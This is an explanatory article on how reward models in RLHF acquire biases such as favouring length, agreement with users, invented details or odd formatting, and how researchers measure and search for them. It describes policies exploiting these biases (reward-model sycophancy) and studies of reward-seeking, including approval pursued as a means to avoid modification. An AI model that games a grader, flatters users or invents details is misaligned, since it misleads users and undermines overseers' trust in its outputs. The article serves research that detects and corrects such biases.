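# How reward models lead language models to insert biased content nobody asked for

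## Reward models, and what it means to insert biased content

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers in place of human judges. Developers train the language model to score well, assuming that people would like high-scoring answers. This assumption can fail. Suppose a user asks for French onion soup and gets a sound recipe, except that one line calls for 30 grams of dark chocolate. The user did not ask for chocolate, and it does not improve the soup. The model learned to add it because recipes with chocolate earned higher scores in training. This is an example of unprompted bias insertion, in which a model adds a feature that raises its score even though the user did not ask for it and it does not help the answer.

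The chocolate bias is one of 52 invented reward model biases described in the generated documents that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used to train a model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their sample test questions ask for dishes where chocolate doesn't belong, such as hummus or Caesar dressing, so the bias makes a good example because it is clearly unhelpful. Biases in real reward models are harder to spot, partly because the features they favor, such as length and lists, sometimes do improve an answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that long answers often score high regardless of how helpful they are. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports biases toward list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds biases in state-of-the-art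 reward models too, including higher scores for the phrasing of particular model families.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training starts from a model that can already write. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Fresh from this stage, it tends to continue a text rather than answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open-weight model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then moves on to gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

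Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of that. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, just as in pretraining. The model then replies in a usable format. But supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to copy examples, and provides no way to indicate that one whole answer is better than another.

Comparisons supply what is missing. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one, which is often easier than writing a good answer from scratch. Developers then fit a reward model to the pile of verdicts. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. The link between verdicts and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

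P(y₁ beats y₂ on prompt x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until its scores make the recorded verdicts as likely as possible. This is equivalent to minimising −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), averaged over all the pairs. The term for a pair is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if the chosen answer is two points below.

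The predicted verdict depends only on the gap between two answers' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no verdict, so a single score means little, and anyone looking for a bias has to compare answers to the same prompt. The raters' reasons also don't enter the loss. If the winning recipes happened to contain chocolate more often than the losing ones, giving points for chocolate can lower the loss, just as giving points for clear instructions can. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. In such cases, it is not easy to say which features deserve the points.

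The last stage is reinforcement learning. Researchers now call the language model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. With no restraint the policy could run off towards whatever odd text happens to score highest, so the standard objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

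maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL( π ‖ π_base )

Here π is the policy and π_base is the fine-tuned model it started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model would rarely have given. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it saw in training, and a policy without the penalty may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. But the penalty measures only distance from the starting model. If the share of recipes containing chocolate rises from one in a hundred to one in ten, the penalty is the same whether or not users like the change.

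The number β sets the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the policy towards high-reward answers. This notation follows *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), and a large β means a weak penalty and strong pressure. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the strength of the penalty instead, so a large β in their formulas means weak pressure.

Best-of-N sampling lets a reward model influence what users see without training the language model. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Suppose the language model puts chocolate in one soup recipe out of ten, and the reward model always ranks those recipes first. The user then sees chocolate 10% of the time with N = 1 and about 81% of the time with N = 16.

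Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage. The best policy for the objective above has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives r(x, y) = (1/β) · log( π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels and the loss can use the policy's probabilities directly. Each update makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO can therefore train a bias in the pairs into the policy without a reward model.

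The whole procedure, from comparisons to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert describes it as one component of what developers now do after pretraining, alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests for code, provides the score. A grader is any automated process that scores a model's outputs, so the term covers both reward models and automatic checks.

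### Pleasing the user and pleasing the reward model

Researchers use "sycophancy" for two things. User sycophancy is endorsing the user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Shapira and colleagues count a view as implied when the user's phrasing reveals it, as when someone asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change. Sheshadri and colleagues use "reward-model sycophancy" to mean doing what the policy has learned that reward models rate highly, whether or not the user wants it.

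Reward-model sycophancy and user sycophancy can occur separately. Suppose a user remarks, correctly, that French onion soup contains no chocolate, and asks for the classic recipe. A model that adds chocolate anyway to gain reward is showing reward-model sycophancy but not user sycophancy, because it is going against the user's view. Now suppose another user claims that searing a steak seals in the juices, which is a popular mistake, and the reward model scores corrections above agreement. A model that agrees with this user is a user sycophant and loses reward as a result. It may have learned to agree from its pretraining text or from the examples in supervised fine-tuning. Such a reward model is plausible. When Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers, the corrections scored higher on average for most prompts.

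Pleasing the user and earning a high score from the reward model often coincide. Sheshadri and colleagues say that exploiting reward-model biases contributes to user sycophancy, which they call a common problem. If raters tend to choose the answer that takes the user's side, the reward model gives points for agreement, and telling the user "you're right" achieves both aims. An observer therefore cannot tell from one agreeable answer which aim the model is pursuing.

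Reward-model sycophancy also includes leaving things out. Another of the invented biases penalises health answers that tell the user to see a doctor. A model exploiting it would omit that advice even for someone who reports slurred speech and a numb face, which is much more harmful than adding chocolate to soup.

### Three explanations for the same chocolate

The claim that a policy "has learned" what reward models rate highly is ambiguous. A policy that puts chocolate in soup may have no concept of a reward model, and at least three explanations of what it learned fit the recipe equally well.

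The simplest explanation is that the model learned only a fixed habit. Training rewarded chocolate in recipes, so the model became more likely to include it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward internally. It points to an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the race because it learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points, which doesn't require understanding how the game is scored.

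A habit can also start in one context and spread to others. Suppose developers rewarded a model for using chocolate only when it was told to play a pastry chef, and the model then added chocolate to soup recipes without that instruction. Someone who searched for a reward that favours chocolate in soup would find none, because the reward applied only to the pastry chef role. Something like this happened in deployed models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of using goblin metaphors to a reward that applied only under a "Nerdy" personality setting.

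The remaining explanation is that the policy represents the grader in some form, has a belief about what the grader rewards, and answers accordingly. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" to mean the degree to which behaviour depends on such beliefs, and treat it as something to measure. Their definition applies whether approval is the policy's final aim or only a means to another one, such as avoiding modification.

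One can separate the explanations by changing what the reward favours, for example from chocolate to cinnamon. Their predictions then depend on how the change reaches the model. If the model gets no further training or information, all three explanations predict that it will keep adding chocolate. Even a policy guided by its belief about the grader will do so, because that belief is now out of date.

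The predictions differ when the model learns of the switch but earns no reward for acting on it. Developers could, for instance, train it on articles reporting that graders now favour cinnamon. A model with a fixed habit would keep adding chocolate, because the habit doesn't depend on that information. The model would also keep adding chocolate if the habit had spread from the pastry-chef instruction, but chocolate should then be most frequent under that instruction and less frequent in requests that resemble it less. A model with a belief-guided policy would switch to cinnamon, even though it has never been rewarded for cinnamon.

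If the developers instead resume training with the new reward and apply it to every kind of recipe, enough training should make the policy add cinnamon under any of the explanations. The final behavior therefore does little to distinguish them, but how the behavior changes during training may be more informative. A fixed habit should fade gradually, as the policy happens to add cinnamon and the scores reinforce it. A belief-guided policy could switch across all recipes as soon as training has made the new preference plain. For a habit that has spread, the result depends heavily on where the developers apply the correction. If they change the reward only under the pastry-chef instruction, the soup recipes may or may not change too, because unlearning won't necessarily spread as the learning did.

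If a model switches to cinnamon after reading that graders favour it, that still doesn't prove the model is trying to please them. A model that aims only to serve the cook might infer that cooks probably like cinnamon too, and change the recipe for the cook's sake. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem, which they call belief transfer. They address it by setting the grader's supposed preference against the user's, so that no single answer can satisfy both.

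The same model's behavior may also have different explanations in different settings. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model might rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason explicitly about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training, so a finding about soup recipes may not hold for code.

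## How a bias in human comparisons becomes a bias in the reward model

Nobody writes down what a reward model should prefer, as someone does when specifying unit tests, so Shapira and colleagues attribute a systematic bias in its scores to the raters' preferences rather than to a bad specification. They work out which patterns of preference produce such a bias.

The quantity to be explained is the reward tilt, which is the mean reward of answers with a given feature minus the mean reward of answers without it, on the same prompt. Here the feature is agreement with a user's false belief. For example, if a user claims that searing a steak seals in the juices, and answers that agree average 1.2 points while answers that correct the user average 0.9, the tilt is +0.3. Both averages weight each answer by how often the starting model would write it.

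### Mixed pairs

A rater may compare two agreeing answers, two corrections, or one of each. Only the mixed pairs can make the reward model favor one kind of answer over the other. The model predicts the rater's choice from the gap between the two scores, so adding three points to every agreeing answer changes its predictions only for mixed pairs. Similarly, comparisons between chocolate soups would show which one people like best, but not whether they want chocolate in soup, no matter how many comparisons were made.

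Shapira and colleagues condense the mixed pairs for a prompt x into one number, the mixed-pair bias statistic:

B(x) = average of log( p / (1 − p) ), where p = P(y₁ beats y₀ on prompt x)

Here y₁ is an agreeing answer, y₀ is a correction, and the average covers all such pairs, weighted by how often the starting model would write each answer. The term log( p / (1 − p) ) is the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. It is zero at 50%, 0.41 at 60%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Below 50% it is negative, so a 40% win rate gives −0.41. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a win rate of p when the agreeing answer's score is higher than the correction's by this amount.

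The paper's Theorem 4 states that if the model of preferences is correct, meaning that some set of scores reproduces every win rate, then the tilt is positive exactly when B is positive. The proof also shows that the tilt equals B when there are unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in choosing scores. The best fit then reproduces each win rate exactly, so the log-odds for each mixed pair equal r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀). Averaging the log-odds over the pairs gives B, and averaging the score differences gives the tilt.

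The statistic describes a single prompt, and it can be positive for users on opposite sides of the same question. Balancing a dataset between believers and sceptics doesn't remove this bias, because the raters may favour whichever side the user takes.

### Why a majority preference is not enough

Suppose that in 90% of mixed pairs the agreeing answer wins with probability 0.6, and in the other 10% it wins with probability 0.01. This could happen if all the corrections are equally good and most of the agreeing answers are slightly more pleasant to read, but one agreeing answer in ten invents a scientific study to back the user up. Raters almost always reject that one. The agreeing answer wins 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 54%, of the mixed comparisons. But the statistic is negative:

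B = 0.9 × log(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.01 / 0.99) = 0.3649 − 0.4595 ≈ −0.09

The reward model therefore favours correction on average, although raters chose agreement more often than not. This happens because log-odds change steeply near 0 and 1, so it takes more than eleven pairs where agreement wins 60% of the time to offset one where it wins 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that the same reversal can occur at any average win rate below 100%.

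Even with a negative average, strong optimisation can push the policy towards the nine in ten agreeing answers that score 0.41 points above every correction.

If a real dataset holds only one verdict per pair, researchers looking for a bias cannot tell a pair that the agreeing answer would lose 99 times in 100 from one it would lose 40 times in 100. They can easily count how often agreeable answers win, but that count does not determine whether the bias is for or against agreement.

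### When no scores fit the preferences

Theorem 4 requires scores that reproduce every win rate, and sometimes no such scores exist. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two corrections, c and d. Answer b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time, and c beats b 64% of the time. No scores can put b above d, d above c, and c above b. Raters with different tastes can together produce a cycle even if each rater is consistent.

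In this case B is +0.316, mostly because b almost always beats d, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward has a tilt of −0.066. The fit cannot reproduce such a high win rate for b over d. It does match the average win rate on mixed pairs, where agreeing answers win only 48% of the time.

Theorem 5 gives the margin that B needs when the model is wrong:

tilt ≥ B − ε / ( δ(1 − δ) )

The error ε is the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the true win rate and the one the fitted model predicts. All true and predicted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. If B is larger than the term after the minus sign, the tilt must be positive.

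How hard this condition is to meet depends mostly on δ. With rates between 10% and 90% and an average error of two percentage points, the margin is 0.02 / 0.09, or 0.22. Agreeing answers would exceed it if they won every mixed pair 56% of the time. If the rates run from 1% to 99%, the same error gives a margin of about 2.0, and agreeing answers would have to win 89% of the time. In the four-answer cycle, the average error is about 0.17 and the margin is almost nine, so a statistic of 0.316 is too small to guarantee anything.

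### Whether people prefer agreeable answers

The theorems do not establish whether raters favour agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of human verdicts on pairs of assistant answers. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness portion and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and how well the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human verdicts from GPT-4's comparisons. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out verdicts, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

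A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points when the other features were held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. Raters in this dataset therefore moderately favoured answers that agreed with the user, even after controlling for truthfulness. A shift from 50% to 56% is a change of 0.24 in log-odds. The regression also used one coefficient per feature for all prompts, so it doesn't separate cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong.

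Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated those users by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid. The model also rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 answers, this grader matched the majority of human labellers 92% of the time. The researchers then applied it to samples from HH-RLHF and two other preference datasets. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

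| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | Users of an open model-ranking site | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

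Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that raters generally like flattery, since the gap is often largest where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is a serious exception, because its largest reported gap is for moral claims that the grader judged invalid.

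These figures make a positive tilt plausible on some prompts but don't establish it. Many of the pairs compare a warmer agreement with a cooler one rather than agreement with correction, so the figures are not mixed-pair statistics. They are also win rates, and a win rate can be above 50% even when the average log-odds is negative.

Answers in preference data also differ in many ways at once, but an experiment can assign agreement at random. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against each poster, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant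 read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

Participants rated the affirming replies higher in quality in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly 9% to 15%. In the live chat, they also rated their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. But people who chatted with the affirming model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

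The experiments are strong evidence that agreement itself can raise a rating, but they don't show how much it would change a comparison. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, and there was no neutral reply. In the live chat, the disapproving model was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference may therefore come from participants disliking a harsh answer rather than liking a flattering one.

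### When the author of the prompt is also the judge

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may choose the answer that feels more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the answer that seems true. If many raters share the user's mistake, it should matter who labels the answers. A user who believes that searing meat seals in the juices will probably mark a correction as an error when judging replies to their own question, while an independent rater may know that the belief is false.

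They conjecture that reward models and policies become more sycophantic when trained on comparisons labelled by the person who wrote the prompt than when trained on comparisons labelled by independent raters, but their paper does not test this.

The newer data partly fit the conjecture. People on Chatbot Arena vote on answers to prompts they typed themselves, and that dataset has by far the largest gap for invalid moral claims. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers, any of which could explain the difference. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues cannot settle the question either, because all their participants judged the replies from the user's position. A direct test would be to show the same prompts and answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers, then compare their judgments.

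### Biases that do not come from the raters' preferences

The theorems assume unlimited comparisons and that each answer to each prompt can be scored independently. A real reward model is a single network trained on limited data, so fitting it to one prompt changes its scores on others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may have good reason to prefer agreement, but the reward model may still learn a broader association between agreement and reward. On the steak prompt, raters might prefer the correction and the reward model might still score agreement higher, because raters usually preferred agreement on other prompts.

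The pretrained model that a reward model is built on is another source of bias. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively high, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships. On average, five of the ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models were relationship words such as "Love", and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.67 were relationship words and 2.33 concerned individual achievement or freedom.

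Different training data could explain this, so the researchers trained their own reward models on both base models, with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. In further runs, bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team used a method that preserves more of the original language model. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the pretrained models assign to these words before any preference training.

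Inherited preferences probably persist partly because few comparisons test them. If raters rarely choose between an answer about love and an answer about freedom, training does little to change the relative scores of the two. The study mainly tested one-word answers, so it is unclear how much inherited preferences affect a full recipe or a page of advice. But it does give developers a way to investigate the cause of a bias. They can train a second reward model on the same comparisons from a different base model. If the bias changes, the raters' preferences alone cannot explain it.

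Some developers replace the human raters with a language model that grades answers against a written rubric, and the rubric can introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics that emphasised some of these values, and with matching rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, models trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressing ones. With randomly chosen values, the rubrics sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

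## Measuring what a reward model wrongly favours

To test whether a reward model favours chocolate in soup, a researcher needs pairs of recipes that answer the same prompt and differ, as far as possible, only in whether they include chocolate. The researcher scores both recipes with the reward model, subtracts the score of the recipe without chocolate from the score of the one with it, and averages the differences over many prompts. A positive average shows that the reward model favours chocolate. To show that it does so wrongly, the researcher also needs evidence that people don't want the chocolate.

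### Producing answers that differ in one feature

The simplest approach is to sample many answers from a language model and sort them by whether they contain the feature. This measures the reward tilt directly, but it can take a lot of samples. If the model puts chocolate in one soup in a thousand, collecting 64 chocolate soups takes about 64,000 recipes.

Shapira and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the language model which kind of answer to write. They used SycophancyEval, a public test set that adds a user's opinion to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's view and never correct it, and 64 with instructions to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from about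 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers. The researchers subtracted the prompt's average score from each score and compared the means of the two groups. They used two language models to write the answers so that the result would not depend on one model's style.

The tilt was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the source datasets and the three reward models, so larger reward models did no better. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's previous answer ("Are you sure?") than when the user tentatively suggested an answer.

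This figure counts prompts, so a tilt of 0.01 counts as much as a tilt of 3. Some of the positive tilts may also be noise. If agreeing answers to a prompt truly scored lower by 0.18 of the standard deviation within each group, the measured tilt would still be positive about one time in six with 64 answers per group. Agreement is also not always a mistake in this test set, since in one prompt template the user suggests the correct answer, and one question asks for the model's favourite colour.

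A more serious problem is that the instructions probably changed more than agreement. A model told never to admit the user could be wrong is likely to sound warmer and more certain than one told to recheck the facts. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly have favoured this encouraging style, and that their study did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Length could also cause an error in the other direction. Corrections may be longer because they explain the mistake, and a reward model that favours length would score them higher, hiding a preference for agreement. The 30–40% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of how often reward models favour agreement itself.

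Rewriting an existing answer keeps more of it constant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses a language model to rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because a language model may change the phrasing of whatever it edits. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of being rewritten.

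Rewrites can still change more than the feature being tested. In the paper's sample pair for length, the short answer says that exercise reduces stress, while the long one also mentions jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. The long answer therefore contains more information, so a reward model could have good reason to prefer it.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, asked language models from three companies to make the smallest edit to an answer that would add a feature, and required an effect to appear with at least two of the three. They checked the edits for 17 features, and for 16 of these, more than 90% of the rewritten answers contained the feature. GPT-5 mini rated most pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else, but it was also one of the three rewriters.

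The tilt, which is measured on sampled answers, is better for predicting what training will make more common, while rewriting is better for finding out what a reward model responds to. Suppose a reward model favours elaborate recipes, which contain chocolate more often than simple ones, but removing the chocolate from a recipe doesn't change its score. A rewriting test would correctly show that chocolate has no effect on the score. Chocolate would still have a positive tilt, and training could make it more common by favouring elaborate recipes. Wang and colleagues give a definition equivalent to the tilt in an appendix, but they don't use it because many features are too rare in sampled answers.

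### Deciding whether the feature is unwanted

The most direct check is to compare a reward model's scores with people's judgements. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for five features (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), collecting three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of responses per feature. It compared the majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons.

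The reward models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but disagreed with the human majority about lists only about 15% of the time. People liked the lists too, so even a very strong preference isn't necessarily a bias. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, they disagreed in 39.4% of pairs.

The sycophancy results show why it matters to compare verdicts pair by pair. Reward models favoured the sycophantic version about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on a substantial share of pairs. If people and a reward model each favour flattery half the time but on different prompts, their overall rates match even though the rewards are often wrong.

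The paper also traces some of these preferences to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, labellers chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The figure for lists was 65.5%. Jargon may have appeared more often in answers that people liked for other reasons. In the controlled pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

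When questions have a known correct answer, researchers can identify a reward model's errors without human votes. *One Bias After Another* tests five reward models on four sets of these questions, covering school maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Four of the models are recent and score well on public leaderboards, while the fifth, DeBERTa, is older. To test agreement with the user, the researchers kept only the questions where the reward model already scored the correct option highest, then added a line in which the user suggested an answer. The table shows how often each model favoured the user's answer.

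| Reward model | User suggests an incorrect answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

A perfect reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The rates also varied between subjects. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured incorrect suggestions on 51.0% of the school maths questions but only 11.7% of those in PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options.

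DeBERTa had chosen the correct answer to all of these questions without a suggestion but, oddly, chose it only 60.2% of the time after the user suggested it. Many of its original choices may have been lucky guesses that any change to the prompt would disrupt. If so, some of its apparent agreement with incorrect suggestions may also be instability. Replacing the suggestion with an irrelevant remark would show how much.

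Agreement with the user can also be useful. The researchers separately tested each reward model on questions it had got wrong without help. When the user suggested the correct answer, AllenAI-Llama-8B switched to it 70–96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 27–50% for Skywork-Llama-8B. A test with only incorrect suggestions would show that AllenAI-Llama-8B is more easily misled, but not that it also benefits more from correct suggestions.

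The length test in the same paper used school maths problems. Each reward model chose between an incorrect solution and a correct one. The correct solution had a short version, averaging 171 words, and a long version, averaging 477. DeBERTa chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was short and 83.7% when it was long, so it favoured length. The four newer models did worse with the long version. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. The paper attributes this to overcorrection, because developers had selected the newer models' training data to remove a preference for long answers. However, a fairly small language model wrote the long solutions, so some of the drop may come from muddled explanations rather than length.

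On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores still tended to rise with answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.27. This doesn't contradict the maths result, because longer answers on the benchmark may be better. A correlation between length and reward therefore isn't enough to establish a bias.

The reward models scored correct answers much lower when they expressed uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered its win rate against a plainly stated incorrect answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school maths, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the hesitant correct answer over the confident incorrect one only 26.5% of the time. A policy trained on these scores could become overconfident.

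All five reward models were also sensitive to where the correct answer appeared in a list of options. When the options were listed in a sentence, DeBERTa was more accurate if the correct answer came last, while the newer models generally did better if it came first. On school maths, DeBERTa's accuracy differed by 37.2 percentage points between the two positions.

The evidence that reward models favour particular models' writing styles is weaker. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how likely each answer was under that model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, although some reached 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers did not rewrite answers to change only their style, so the correlations may partly reflect differences in content or quality.

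### Searching for biases nobody has named

All the tests above begin with a feature that a researcher already suspects of being a bias. Wang and colleagues instead had language models propose the features. They studied the reward model Skywork-V2-8B (listed as Skywork-Llama-8B in the table above), which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the reward on average and a judge chooses the version with the feature less than half the time. To save money, they used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead of people.

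The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as medical advice and ideas for TikTok videos, and used language models to generate prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored their answers. Another language model then received several answers to the same prompt with their scores and listed features that distinguished the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. The researchers reversed the scores it saw so that the answers with the highest rewards appeared worst, which encouraged it to look for flaws in them. They also didn't tell it about reward model biases, so that it would be less likely to repeat well-known ones.

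Each candidate feature then went through a rewriting test. The search kept the candidates that best combined a large gain in reward with a low win rate from the judge. A language model proposed four variations on each candidate kept, and the cycle repeated. Over five rounds, the search tested 320 candidates per topic.

On the topic of the assistant's opinions on politics, one line of candidates began with a single sampled answer that contained a typo. The first candidate, "contains minor spelling or typographical errors", lowered the reward by 0.40 points. The next, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76, but the one after that, extra spacing between words, raised it by 0.91. The final version, triple spaces between words, raised the reward by 0.41, although the judge chose it only 3% of the time. The search would have missed this bias if it had discarded every candidate that initially lowered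 the reward. When the researchers tested triple spacing on the other topics, they found the same preference on most conversational prompts that called for plain text.

Testing so many candidates risks false discoveries. If none of 320 features had any effect, about 16 would still pass a 5% significance threshold. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the final candidates on new prompts, with all three rewriters and a stricter threshold. They also removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't object to. This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics, including ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and telling people who wanted help with misconduct which mistakes get others caught. In a last test on unseen prompts, ten of the 17 showed significant effects for both the reward model and the judge.

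Another candidate was an invented quotation from an official. When a user asked about a correction in a newspaper, the original answer said it couldn't provide information about specific articles. The rewritten version added a denial from a made-up editor-in-chief. The researchers suspected a broader preference for invented details, so they wrote their own description of that bias and tested it on questions about plausible but fictitious events. Adding invented details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of that size means the altered answer has about a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge chose the altered answers only 15.6% of the time. This bias is far more worrying than triple spacing, because users may not notice that the details are false.

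### What the methods can miss

Tests of features chosen in advance can miss biases that their designers didn't think of, and few designers would probably think to test triple spaces. Automated search can find some of these biases, but it also misses some.

Wang and colleagues added artificial biases to a reward model, such as a bonus for answers that begin with "Sure", to test whether a language model could identify them. The language model could propose the right feature even when random noise largely hid its effect on the scores. But it did best when some of the sampled answers had the feature and others didn't. If no sampled soup recipe contains chocolate, the language model has little reason to propose chocolate. Later rounds, which vary earlier candidates, can reach features that are absent from the samples, as happened with triple spacing, but only if an earlier candidate leads to them.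 With the same number of candidates, five rounds of variation found more biases than a single large batch, but the researchers ran each version only once.

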